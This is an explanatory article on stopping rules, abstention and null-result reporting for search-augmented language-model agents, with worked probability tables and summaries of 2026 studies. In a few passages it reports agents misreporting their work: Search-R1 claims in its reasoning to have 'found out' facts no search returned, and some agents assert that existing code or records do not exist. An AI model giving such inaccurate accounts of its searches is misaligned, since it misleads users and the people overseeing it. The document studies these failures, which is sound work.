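Let *q* be the probability, before any search, that the source holds the answer. Let *d* be the probability that one query finds the answer if it is there. If the source holds the answer, one query misses it with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If the answer is absent, every query fails.

An agent can therefore reach *n* failures in two ways. The answer is present and every query missed it, which has probability q(1 − d)ⁿ, or the answer is absent, which has probability 1 − q. Dividing the first probability by the sum of both gives the chance that the answer is there after all:

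P(present after n failures) = q(1 − d)ⁿ / [q(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − q]

The next query succeeds with *d* times that probability. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, each query subtracts 0.05, and stopping without an answer is worth 0. Another query is then worth making as long as its chance of success is above 5%. The agent only has to look one query ahead. Each failure lowers the next query's chance of success, so if the next query isn't worth making, no later one will be either.

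The table starts from q = 0.8 and compares a source that is easy to search (d = 0.5) with one that is hard to search (d = 0.1).

| Failures so far | Answer present, d = 0.5 | Next query succeeds, d = 0.5 | Answer present, d = 0.1 | Next query succeeds, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 40.00% | 80.0% | 8.00% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 33.33% | 78.3% | 7.83% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 16.67% | 74.5% | 7.45% |
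| 5 | 11.1% | 5.56% | 70.3% | 7.03% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 2.94% (stop) | 68.0% | 6.80% |
| 13 | – | – | 50.4% | 5.04% |
| 14 | – | – | 47.8% | 4.78% (stop) |

With the easy source, the agent should stop after six failures, when there is about a 6% chance that the answer is there. With the hard source, it should stop after fourteen, when the chance is still about 48%. Stopping can therefore be right even when the agent has not shown that the answer is absent. Over 100 questions put to the hard source, the agent would stop without finding an answer on about 38, and the source would hold the answer to 18 of those. Over 100 questions put to the easy source, it would stop without finding an answer on about 21, and the source would hold the answer to one of those.

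A source can also be so hard to search that even the first query isn't worth running. At d = 0.06, for example, that query has a 4.8% chance of success, even though the answer is probably in the source.

An agent with a plausible answer in memory should stop searching sooner. If, under the same scoring that sets the answering threshold, giving the remembered answer is worth 0.4 on average, a successful search adds only 0.6. The agent should then stop after five failed searches of the easy source and not search the hard one.

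### Why rephrased queries break the calculation

The formula assumes that each query has an independent chance of finding the answer, which isn't true of rewordings of the same query. "Edwin Hallam architect died" and "E. Hallam obituary" mean nearly the same thing, so a tool that ranks passages by meaning will return many of the same passages for both. If the first query missed the answer, the second probably will too.

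An extreme case shows how far off the formula can be. Suppose that for half of the questions whose answer is in the source, any wording of the query finds it, and for the other half, the page uses such different terms that no wording does. The first query still has d = 0.5, and its failure still lowers the probability that the answer is present from 80% to 67%. Further failures add no information, so after six the true probability is still 67%, while the formula gives 6%. Once the first query has failed, no rewording can succeed, but the formula gives the second query a 33% chance.

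An agent that relied on the formula would make five pointless queries and then conclude, without good reason, that the answer was almost certainly absent. After the first failure, it should instead try a different kind of query or a different source.

Real searches show some of this dependence. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the passages from each search differed from earlier ones, and found that the difference fell rapidly after the first search. In *Harness-Search*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared each query's terms with those of the first query and found that several systems drifted back towards their original wording as the search went on. Liu and Zhu found that agents seldom issue the same query twice in a row, so a program that counts only exact repeats would miss most of the overlap.

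Questions also differ in difficulty. Repeated failures are more likely on a question where each query has a low chance of success, so *d* should fall with each failure, even if the queries are independent.

Instead of estimating *q* and *d*, an operator can measure how often the next search succeeds after *n* failures. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) provides figures that allow a rough version of this. The agent, Search-R1, worked on 200 questions from HotpotQA. A separate answering step gave 37 correct answers with no search, and 68, 86, 92 and 94 with budgets of one to four searches.

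The first search therefore produced a net gain of 31 correct answers on the 163 questions that were still wrong (19%), and the second gained 18 on 132 (14%). The third gained 6 on 114 (5.3%), and the fourth 2 on 108 (1.9%). With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the third is just worth running and the fourth isn't. The gains are net because a search can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Six questions are too few to set a search limit reliably. The method requires known answers to past questions, but not to the current one.

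### Scoring each search by what it adds

Rather than use a count of failures, a program can look at what the latest searches contributed. Xiong and colleagues do this in a training method called DeepControl. After each search, a controller scores the results:

utility = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty is high when the new passages differ from even the most similar ones retrieved earlier. Effectiveness is how much reading the new evidence raises the probability the model gives to the correct answer, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If utility stays below 0.2 for two searches in a row, the controller adds "Stop searching" to the text the model reads.

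The controller can also prolong a search. If the model tries to answer after two searches that each scored at least 0.3, but still gives the correct answer a low probability, the controller has it search once more.

The controller uses the correct answer, so it can't run on a real user's question. It is active in 90% of training attempts during the first two passes through the data, then in 50%, 20% and finally none, so that the finished model can stop without it. Soudani and colleagues' tracker also checks for searches that return nothing new, but it works while the agent is in use.

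Utility can be low because the source has nothing to offer or because the agent already has all it needs, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. The rule could also fail to stop a hopeless search if the irrelevant passages differed enough from one another, because a novelty score of 0.4 is enough to keep utility from falling below 0.2.

DeepControl raised average accuracy on seven question sets by 9.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 8.6 for a 3-billion one, compared with Search-R1 trained from the same instruction-following models. Its lead over a stronger 7-billion version of Search-R1 was only 4.7 points. Much of the gain comes from another part of the method, which shows the model a short summary of each passage and lets it choose which to open. Removing the messages about stopping and continuing lowered the smaller model's average from 41.1% to 38.0% by the paper's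 figure, or to 37.4% if one averages the individual scores.

With the method, the smaller model made fewer searches on Natural Questions than a version trained without control (1.6 instead of 2.0), but more on the multi-step questions of HotpotQA (2.4 instead of 1.8). Its stopping points were good, since forcing one more search before it answered lowered accuracy by about two points on both sets, and removing its last search lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 points.

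These results come from questions with known answers. On an unanswerable question, the controller would have no correct answer from which to compute effectiveness. Xiong and colleagues also tested a variant that doesn't need the correct answer for this calculation. It measures how much new evidence changes the model's beliefs about the candidate answers and reduces its uncertainty. The smaller model averaged 37.3% with this variant, compared with 41.1% with the standard method and 32.5% for the comparable Search-R1. Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether either version helps a model give up on a question.

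### Checking whether every step has evidence

Other rules instead stop a search once it has succeeded. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) first lists the claims that an answer would need. For the town-hall question, the claims would be that a certain person designed the hall and that this person died in a certain year. After each search, a small model trained for the purpose compares every new sentence with every claim and labels the pair a match, a partial match or no match. Searching ends when every claim has a match.

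The claims came from one of two sources. The first was the test sets' own annotations, which state the facts behind each answer and wouldn't exist for a user's question. The second was a language model that wrote the claims from the question alone, which requires no correct answer at run time. The agent was a 3-billion-parameter model that could search up to eight times and used all eight searches on 78–88% of questions. The tests used three sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue.

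| Question set | Searches, annotated claims | Accuracy, annotated claims | Searches, generated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | −37% | 18.4% → 19.9% | −17% |
| HotpotQA | −45% | 30.6% → 29.7% | −18% |
| MuSiQue | −20% | 8.3% → 8.6% | −2% |

With generated claims, the researchers could rule out an accuracy loss of more than two points on all three sets. But even a two-point loss would be large on MuSiQue, where the agent was right only about 8% of the time to begin with. Although the agent ran fewer searches, the total number of tokens rose in every test because the checking model read so much text. The time per question on HotpotQA still fell by 14% with generated claims.

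A larger agent, with 7 billion parameters, almost always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it stopped before every claim had a match. Roh and Han used HALT to make it continue on those questions until every claim had a match or it had used all eight searches. With generated claims, the added searches raised overall accuracy by 7.1 points on HotpotQA, 2.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 3.6 on MuSiQue.

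In the same test, with annotated claims, the agent had stopped too early on 511 HotpotQA questions. Further searching completed the evidence for 57% of them, and accuracy on those questions rose by 26.2 points. On the other 43%, the agent used the rest of its budget without completing the evidence, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points. HALT has no rule for giving up on such questions.

These experiments all used small pools of paragraphs that always contained the evidence. When Roh and Han had the 3-billion agent search the whole of Wikipedia, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.6% to 10.9%. HALT ended only 6.4% of the searches, down from 67.6%, and saved 4% of them in total. The paper describes the stopping rule as abstaining here, but the agent did not abstain. It kept searching, and the experiment still scored an answer at the end.

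A developer could use the rule for abstention by withholding the answer whenever at least one claim has no match. On the 64 or so questions where HALT ended the search, 39.1% of answers were correct, more than three times the overall rate. But those were only about 25 of the 109 correct answers, so the developer would lose the other 84 or so. This calculation also relies on the annotated claims.

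### The cost of one mistaken stop

Luo trained a 2-billion-parameter judge to read the question and everything retrieved so far, decide whether the material was enough to answer it, and identify what was missing. The judge doesn't check a list of claims and isn't given the correct answer. Search-R1 was unchanged and could run up to four searches, but the search ended early if the judge's score for "sufficient" passed a threshold.

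Search-R1 made 523 searches on the first 200 questions, and 143 of them (27%) came when the passages it had already gathered were enough for a correct answer. A perfect stopping rule could have removed these searches without losing any of Search-R1's correct answers.

The trained judge achieved much less. On 800 new questions, the number of searches fell from 2,081 to 2,004, or 3.7%, and accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.3%. The judge ended 69 searches early, and in 27 of those cases the evidence at that point didn't yield the correct answer. Search-R1 would have got many of those 27 wrong anyway, so only six answers changed from right to wrong, while one changed from wrong to right.

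A judge can be good at assessing evidence and still make a poor stopping rule, because it checks the evidence repeatedly and a single mistaken "sufficient" ends the search. If a judge made that mistake 5% of the time, independently at each check, it would wrongly end about 19% of searches within four checks.

An earlier judge that gave only a yes or no ranked states of evidence better than the untrained model did, but it cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4, and accuracy fell from 36.5% to 31.5%. Requiring the judge to list what was missing raised the average to 2.4 searches and accuracy to 35.5%.

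The threshold is also hard to set. Luo chose one at which 91% of the judge's decisions to stop were right on a validation set, but there were only 11 such decisions. On the new questions, the accuracy of these decisions fell to 62%.

*CaRT* (2025) trains the agent itself to decide when to stop, using pairs of nearly identical trajectories. The agent should stop in one trajectory, but a small change in the other means it still lacks information. The agent learns from a written explanation of each decision, so it needs no separate judge or correct answer when in use. The method improved efficiency and success rates over other fine-tuning methods in mathematics and in medical diagnosis, where the agent questions a patient. Neither task involves searching documents, and both test whether the agent knows enough rather than whether it should give up.

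### An auditor that can refuse a stop

In Wang and colleagues' system, the model that searches can only propose to stop. A second model, the auditor, then reads the documents set aside as evidence and tries to write an answer from them. If it judges the answer complete, consistent and supported by the documents, it returns the verdict "answer_ready" and the search ends. Otherwise, it returns "search_more" and identifies what is missing, and the searching model must change direction.

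The auditor doesn't need to be given the correct answer, but it has no verdict for a failed search. On the town-hall question, it would flag the missing date of death each time and send the agent back to search until the run reached its 40-turn limit.

The system is good at finding evidence that exists. With gpt-oss-20b on BrowseComp-Plus, it ended with 57.8% of the relevant documents in its evidence set, while the best rival system using the same model had 29.9%. Without the auditor, its figure was 52.1%. These percentages don't measure how many answers were correct, and the gain came from searching more. In a comparison of token use, the system used about 260,000 tokens, 13% more than the most thorough rival.

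Wang and colleagues also examined what happened after 2,944 refusals. In 1,277, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer, so it had failed to select or combine the evidence correctly. In the other 1,667, at least one such document was missing, and further searching found a missing document in 347 of these cases (21%).

That 21% is roughly the kind of figure the stopping calculation needs for *d*, but it covers a series of queries rather than one. It also comes from cases where the source held the evidence. When the source might not hold the answer to a user's question, the chance of success is lower from the start.

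Raising the limit from 40 turns to 80 didn't help. The share of relevant documents in the final set went from 57.8% to 56.2%, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs, while the average time per question rose from 52 seconds to 72. The agent had found most of what it was going to find by turn 40, so letting it abandon hopeless searches would have saved time with little loss in results.

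### A separate exit for failure

The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (Dong, Lin and Ding, 2026) labels each retrieved document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, gives the label a confidence score, and keeps all the documents in a growing pool. After each round, a language model judges whether the pool is sufficient to answer the question. If it is, the system answers at once. If not, the model lists what is missing, which sources conflict and which lines of search have proved useless, and uses that list to write the next query.

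The model can abstain for a failed search only in the last round, which is the fifth or sixth depending on the set-up. It does so if important parts of the question still lack support, the newest documents are mostly unhelpful, and the same lines of search keep failing. It can check all of this without knowing the correct answer. The town-hall agent would meet all three conditions and could report that it had found no date of death.

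With GPT-4.1-mini, the system answered 51.1% of 2,000 HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for the best other retrieval method tested. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 50.8% against 45.5%. Keeping a record of failed searches seems to have helped, since the 2WikiMultihopQA score fell to 47.1% when the researchers dropped irrelevant documents from the pool. They don't report how many searches the early exit saved, how often the system abstained, or whether it was right to abstain, so the value of the failure exit is still unmeasured.

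Waiting for the final round wastes little when there are only five, but a great deal in a system that allows 40 turns. The model could check for the same signs of failure after any round. But unless the search tool reports that it found nothing reliable, the model has to judge from the passages alone, and it would sometimes stop when the next query would have succeeded. Under the stopping calculation, that loss is acceptable once the next query's expected benefit is too small to justify running it.

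## Search tools that report finding nothing

If a search tool reported when it found nothing, an agent wouldn't have to infer this from irrelevant passages. Chandradevan and colleagues tested how seven agents react when the tool returns a null result instead of passages. They didn't train the agents to handle null results, and the tool's description doesn't mention them. Two open models abstained on nearly every unanswerable question, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory.

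### How to make a question unanswerable

The researchers ran every question twice, once with the full index and once without the articles that the dataset lists as sources for the answer. They kept only the questions that passed a series of checks, which removed most candidates.

| Requirement | Natural Questions left | HotpotQA questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 2,837 | 5,918 |
| Answer has a suitable type and length | 2,402 | 5,166 |
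| Source articles are in the index | 2,063 | 4,211 |
| A source passage contains the answer | 1,989 | 4,035 |
| Answer appears in at most 2,000 passages | 1,281 | 2,935 |
| A source passage with the answer ranks in the top 20 | 748 | 1,634 |
| No answer in the top 50 after the deletion | 257 | 783 |

The check on answer type excluded yes/no answers, numbers, years and very short or long answers, because these are hard to remove from the collection or make the response hard to score. The town-hall question would fail this check because its answer is a year. The limit of 2,000 passages is needed because during each search the tool also removes any remaining passage that contains the answer. For an answer as common as "London", that would remove much of the collection. Of the items that passed the checks, the test used all 257 from Natural Questions and a sample of 300 from HotpotQA.

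The extra filter removed something in 27% of searches. It did so more often for the Claude models than for the others, because the Claude models often searched for an answer they already suspected, as the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* did. The researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that agents had seen while the hole was in place and found none that contained an accepted answer or came from a deleted article. This test is narrow, however, because the surviving questions have short, distinctive answers that few passages mention.

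### Five ways to report a miss

Agents could search up to eight times, and the standard prompt told them to reply "unknown" if they couldn't answer. In the main test the tool had a perfect signal, meaning that it refused to return passages when the answer was missing and never when it was present. The researchers tried five responses:

- Bare token: the string "NULL_RESULT" and nothing else.
- Empty list: a list of results with no entries.
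- Explanation: the token, followed by "No reliable results were found for this query" and a warning that the index may lack the information.
- Directive: the explanation, plus advice to try a different query or answer "unknown" if the search results can't settle the question.
- Soft warning: a notice that the results are low-confidence and may be irrelevant, followed by the usual passages.

The next table compares the ordinary tool with the explanation on unanswerable questions. The figures are averages of the two question sets.

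| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, explanation | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 14% | 52% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 96% | 94% |

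When the search tool returned a null result, abstention across the two Qwen models and Haiku rose from 24.4% to 83.7% and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%, so nearly all the new abstentions replaced wrong answers. Abstention for these three models was 51 percentage points higher with the null result than with a system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when the search results contain no supporting evidence. Telling Qwen3-8B in advance that the tool might refuse made almost no difference.

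Much of this effect may come from withholding the passages rather than from the message. Most wrong answers with the ordinary tool contained text copied from irrelevant passages, and a null result contains no passages to copy. The next table gives the abstention rate for each response, again averaged over the two question sets.

| Tool response | Qwen3-8B | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Search-R1 |
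|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual passages | 13.8% | 28.2% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Usual passages, instruction in prompt | 18.6% | 36.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% | Not run |
| Soft warning with passages | 18.3% | 29.4% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Bare token | 89.7% | 49.7% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Empty list | 91.2% | 48.5% | 2.8% | Not run | 0.0% |
| Explanation | 94.0% | 57.3% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Directive | 96.8% | 80.7% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 4.6% |

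Returning an empty list helped Qwen3-8B almost as much as returning an explanation. The soft warning, which left the passages in place, barely helped. Developers using a similar model could get most of the benefit by returning an empty list, if the tool could recognise irrelevant matches.

The wording mattered much more for Haiku. On Natural Questions, it abstained on 34.2% of questions after the explanation and 69.6% after the directive. On HotpotQA, the figures were 80.3% and 91.7%. The explanation may have had less effect on Natural Questions because Haiku remembered more of the answers. With the ordinary tool and the answers missing, 34% of its responses on Natural Questions were neither wrong nor abstentions, compared with 11% on HotpotQA. Many of these were probably correct answers from memory.

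### Agents that ignore the null result

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 together abstained on 1.4% of unanswerable questions with the ordinary tool and 3.2% with the explanation. They answered from memory and were right about 37% of the time. With the explanation, about 43% of their responses were wrong, and most of the rest gave no final answer. They also seem to have answered some questions without searching, since Opus received a null result on only 88.3% of the Natural Questions items and 82.3% of the HotpotQA items with a tool that refused every miss.

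The instruction in the system prompt raised these two models' abstention rate by 16 percentage points, to 17.3%, but lowered their rate of wrong answers by only five points. On balance, most of the added abstentions therefore replaced correct answers from memory or responses without a final answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the user wants answers from memory. The increase in abstention suggests that these models treat a search that finds nothing as information about the tool, and a system prompt as a rule about how to answer.

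Search-R1, whose training rewarded only correct final answers, almost never abstained under any wording. In its reasoning, it routinely reported results that no search had returned. After four null results in a row, with no passages, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes is Polonius, which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from its searches. Withholding the passages removed text this agent might have copied but did not reduce its false answers much, and 94% of its responses were still wrong.

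A capable model can also follow a tool's message too closely. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to outside services. When a login had expired, the agents could repair it with a login tool. When the error message gave only the cause, GPT-6 Astra completed 75% of the tasks. When the message also suggested a terminal command, which the agent could not run, GPT-6 Astra completed 6% and usually left the repair to the user. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell less, from 76% to 58%.

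The tasks and model families differ, so this doesn't contradict the Claude results, but it shows that greater capability alone doesn't determine whether an agent follows a tool's message. The wording of a null result may also matter. Across Xu and Wu's five models, a rate-limit message containing only "Wait before retrying." led to recovery in 6% of runs, compared with 88% when the message also specified the call to repeat. The directive likewise specifies actions that any search agent can take, since it can always run another query or answer "unknown". Advice to consult a library catalogue would be useless to an agent with only one search tool.

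### Detecting a miss from the scores

In the main test, the tool had a record of which answers the researchers had deleted. A real tool has to estimate whether its results contain an answer, and the easiest evidence to get is the scores it used to rank them. Developers often set a minimum score and discard everything below it. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) shows that this works poorly because a passage about the right subject can score highly even if it fails a condition in the question, such as a date.

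The shape of the list is often more informative. Suppose that two queries both have a top score of 0.85. If the next scores fall away quickly, one passage stands out and may well be the right one. If they are all close to 0.85, the tool has probably found many passages on the subject and none that fits the question. The simplest measure of shape is the score gap:

score gap = highest score − score of the *k*-th result

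Holdcroft and colleagues tested these measures with 11 search methods by checking how often a successful search received a higher confidence value than a failed one, where chance is 50%. On questions that required logical reasoning, this happened only 52–61% of the time with the top score, depending on the method, and 61–65% with the score gap. The score gap was still a weak signal, but it helped a language model choose which questions to answer from the results. When the model answered every question, 63.5% of its answers were correct. When it answered only the tenth of questions with the highest confidence, 74.1% were correct using the score gap and 65.8% using the top score.

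A predictor trained on many such measures can do better. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, combined 24 of them to predict whether the top ten pages would include one that fully answered the query. Across eight subject areas, the predictor ranked successful searches above failed ones 85.6% of the time. A language-model judge that read the pages did so 64.9% of the time and took 6.3 seconds per query, compared with the predictor's 2 milliseconds. However, the predictor had been trained on labelled queries from each area, and its figure fell to 70.6% on areas it hadn't seen.

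Chandradevan and colleagues got much weaker results from a predictor built on 14 statistics of the search scores, which caught only 16.0% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items for Qwen3-8B. This may be because only a few articles were removed from the index, so the remaining passages on the same subject could still score well. In Veselý and colleagues' test with documents from the Czech nuclear regulator, the unanswerable questions were about topics missing altogether, so the scores were unusually flat and the predictor in that test could recognise them. A less likely reason is that Chandradevan and colleagues' search tool matches words. Holdcroft and colleagues found that the score gap hardly improves on the top score for that kind of search, but a second version of the tool, which rescored the same passages by meaning, led to even fewer catches (13.6%).

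Qwen3-8B abstained about as often as before when the ordinary tool displayed the scores alongside the passages, so giving the agent the scores does not replace a detector.

### Rerankers and language-model judges

A reranker reads the query together with each passage and gives the passage a new relevance score. Chandradevan and colleagues used an existing reranker without further training and had the tool refuse when even the best passage scored below a cutoff. They chose two cutoffs, one allowing false alarms on at most 5% of the answerable calibration questions and the other on at most 10%. The score-based predictor used the 5% limit. A third detector used Qwen3-8B itself to judge whether each passage could support an answer or supply a step towards one. The tool dropped the passages that failed and refused if none remained. This detector had no limit on false alarms.

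In the Qwen3-8B results below, a miss counts as caught if the tool refused at least one search on an unanswerable question, and a false alarm is at least one refusal on an answerable question.

| Detector | Misses caught, Natural Questions | False alarms, Natural Questions | Misses caught, HotpotQA | False alarms, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based predictor | 16.0% | 5.4% | 37.0% | 7.0% |
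| Reranker, 5% limit | 25.7% | 4.3% | 39.3% | 6.0% |
| Reranker, 10% limit | 46.3% | 8.2% | 61.0% | 11.3% |
| Language-model judge | 61.1% | 28.4% | 71.0% | 34.3% |

The reranker with the 5% limit beat the score-based predictor on both measures. The judge caught the most misses, but only by refusing more than a quarter of the answerable questions.

An agent may still answer after the tool catches a miss. With the score-based predictor, the tool refused at least once on 37.0% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions, but Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose by only 13.4 points, to 25.7%. After a refusal, an agent can run another query, and if the detector doesn't fire again, the agent receives irrelevant passages that it can copy from. If a detector has an independent 75% chance of catching each failed search, it will catch three out of three only 42% of the time. When the perfect signal was degraded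 to catch 75% of misses and fire wrongly 5% of the time, Qwen3-8B abstained on 61.9% of the Natural Questions items and 40.3% of the HotpotQA ones.

Detectors may also behave differently with a new agent. The researchers set the cutoffs using Qwen3-8B's queries. With Haiku, the score-based predictor raised false alarms on 13.6% of answerable Natural Questions items instead of 5.4%, perhaps because Haiku ran more searches, each of which could trigger the detector. It also caught more of the misses (45.9%), but Haiku's abstention rate rose only from 15.6% to 18.7%.

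### False alarms when most questions have answers

The experiment used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, but users may mostly ask questions that the collection can answer. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, and that a detector flags 16% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 unanswerable questions and 45 answerable ones, which is nearly three false alarms for every correct flag.

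In general, if *b* is the share of questions that are unanswerable, *r* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate on the rest, then:

share of alarms that are true = br / [br + (1 − b)f]

With b = 0.1, r = 0.16 and f = 0.05, this gives 0.016/0.061, so about 26% of the detector's alarms are correct. In a test set split evenly between answerable and unanswerable questions, 76% would be correct. True and false alarms are equally common when about 24% of questions are unanswerable. Some collections have search failure rates around that level. Across Veselý and colleagues' eight subject areas, the share of queries with no fully sufficient page in the top ten results ranged from 21.8% (physics) to 48.4% (human resources).

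Catching more misses doesn't necessarily lower the ratio of false alarms to true ones. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, the figures for Natural Questions work out to about 4.2 false alarms per true alarm for the language-model judge and about 1.5 for the reranker with the 5% limit.

Even an accurate judge raises many false alarms when insufficient search results are uncommon. In *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether a set of passages contained enough information to answer a question. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 examples. The published scores imply that it caught about 92% of the insufficient cases and wrongly rejected about 6% of the sufficient ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions lacked sufficient passages, it would correctly flag about 92 questions and wrongly flag about 58.

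Google has tried warnings of this kind on human users. According to Search Engine Land's *Google Search experiments with showing less relevant search results when requested*, one trial notice, saying that the results didn't seem very relevant, appeared for too many queries. The version Google launched in April 2020 warned that there weren't "any great matches" but still let people read the results (9to5Google, 2020). A soft warning like this does a human reader little harm when it is wrong, but it had almost no effect on the agents.

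### What a false alarm costs

Chandradevan and colleagues' results show that a false refusal often doesn't deprive the user of the answer, although they warn that it does. With the score-based predictor, Qwen3-8B received at least one false alarm on 5.4% of the answerable Natural Questions items (about 14 questions), but its accuracy fell only from 31.5% to 31.1%, a net loss of one correct answer. With the judge, it received false alarms on about 73 questions, and its accuracy fell to 30.4%, a net loss of three.

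One reason is that Qwen3-8B got more than two-thirds of the answerable questions wrong even without the judge, so many of the false alarms were on questions it would have missed. An agent can also search again after a false alarm and still find the answer. The judge also drops individual passages, which sometimes helps by removing distractions. Opus 5.5's accuracy on the same questions rose from 54.1% to 58.4% with the judge.

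The losses were larger on HotpotQA, where an agent needs several facts to answer a question. With the judge, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 24.0%, and Haiku's fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. Haiku received a false alarm on more than half of the questions.

For Qwen3-8B on Natural Questions, even the score-based predictor could be worth using. It lowered wrong answers on unanswerable questions from 79.0% to 69.6%. In a set of 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, it would prevent about nine wrong answers to the unanswerable questions and lose three or four correct answers to the others. The estimate of three or four is rough because it is based on a difference of one question in 257.

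Abstaining when the tool correctly reports that it found no answer can also lose a correct answer that the agent would have remembered. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. An operator who accepts answers from memory may therefore want the tool to report the miss and let the agent answer with a disclosure, instead of requiring "unknown".

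A cutoff that looks safe on a small sample may fail on new questions. In the single-author preprint *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) studied questions that need several passages to answer. The search missed at least one needed passage for 14.5% to 62.1% of them, depending on the question set and search method. Bacellar chose the lowest cutoff that met a target error rate on half the questions, then applied it to the other half. The error rate on the other half exceeded the target in 56–67% of repeated random splits.

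A stricter method accepts a cutoff only if the error rate is probably below the target after allowing for chance in the sample. Suppose the target is 20% and 18 of the 100 questions above a cutoff are failures. The simple rule accepts the cutoff, but the true rate could easily be 25%, so the stricter one rejects it and tries another. Bacellar found that this method met the target with the stated confidence, but the system answered fewer questions. If no cutoff qualifies, the system abstains on everything, and the operator can then collect more labelled questions or accept a higher error rate.

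## What an accurate report of a failed search says

When a search fails, the agent still has to tell the user what the failure means. In the town-hall example, it could say that it did not find the architect's date of death, that the collection does not contain the date, or that no record of the date exists. These claims need different amounts of evidence, and agents often claim more than their searches support.

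### Three claims about absence

"I did not find it" describes the agent's own searches, so the trajectory alone is enough to support it. The trajectory contains the queries the agent ran and their results, none of which gave the date.

"This source does not contain it" is a claim about the whole collection, so an agent should make it only after seeing everything there that could hold the date. Reading the five top-ranked passages isn't enough. Even when an agent is right to stop, there may still be a 48% chance that the collection contains the answer. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) sets a rule for agents that look for objects in a simulated household. The agent may say that a cup isn't in a cupboard only if it opened the cupboard, received a complete list of the contents and the cup wasn't on the list. It can't conclude anything about other cupboards from that list.

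To report that something does not exist, an agent needs a complete record of every place the thing could be, or a positive statement that rules it out. *LLMpedia* (2026) applies this standard when a language model checks claims about a subject. The model may mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, for example by giving a different founding year. If the evidence doesn't mention the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient".

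Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, state the condition formally. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence doesn't mention the thing asked about, the answer "no" is justified only when:

the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

Suppose a user asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has a certain phrase in its title. The agent can justify a "no" only with a complete index of all the tracks. Twenty keyword-search results without the phrase are not enough because the list is incomplete, and neither is a complete index of the main track, because it omits the other tracks.

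Min and colleagues tested three models on 2,500 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same question and facts, but only one had evidence complete enough to justify a "no". The table compares a plain prompt with one that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Unjustified "no", plain prompt | Unjustified "no", rule and reasoning | Needless "unknown", plain prompt | Needless "unknown", rule and reasoning |
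|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 27.9% | 21.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 24.8% | 0.9% | 4.9% |

The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source whether the evidence was complete. Even with the rule and reasoning, they answered "unknown" to only 7–22% of the incomplete examples of this kind. Search agents are usually in this position, because a list of ranked passages comes without a statement of what the tool left out.

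Other designs require the agent to justify a "no". *GroundEval* (2026) includes a question about whether anyone wrote a review after a certain incident. The agent must correctly answer "no" and must also have checked the places where the review would be. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, distinguishes a lookup that worked and found nothing from one that failed, so that the agent doesn't report zero capacity when the database timed out. If the lookup worked, whether an empty result justifies a "no" depends on what the source covers.

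### Denying that existing code exists

In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026) found agents making the strongest claim when it was false. They tested two kinds of agent, each running on four models, with 720 questions about 15 Python projects. One kind searched an index that returned the ten pieces of code closest in meaning to the query. The other used a planner that sent a sub-agent to explore the files and return a summary.

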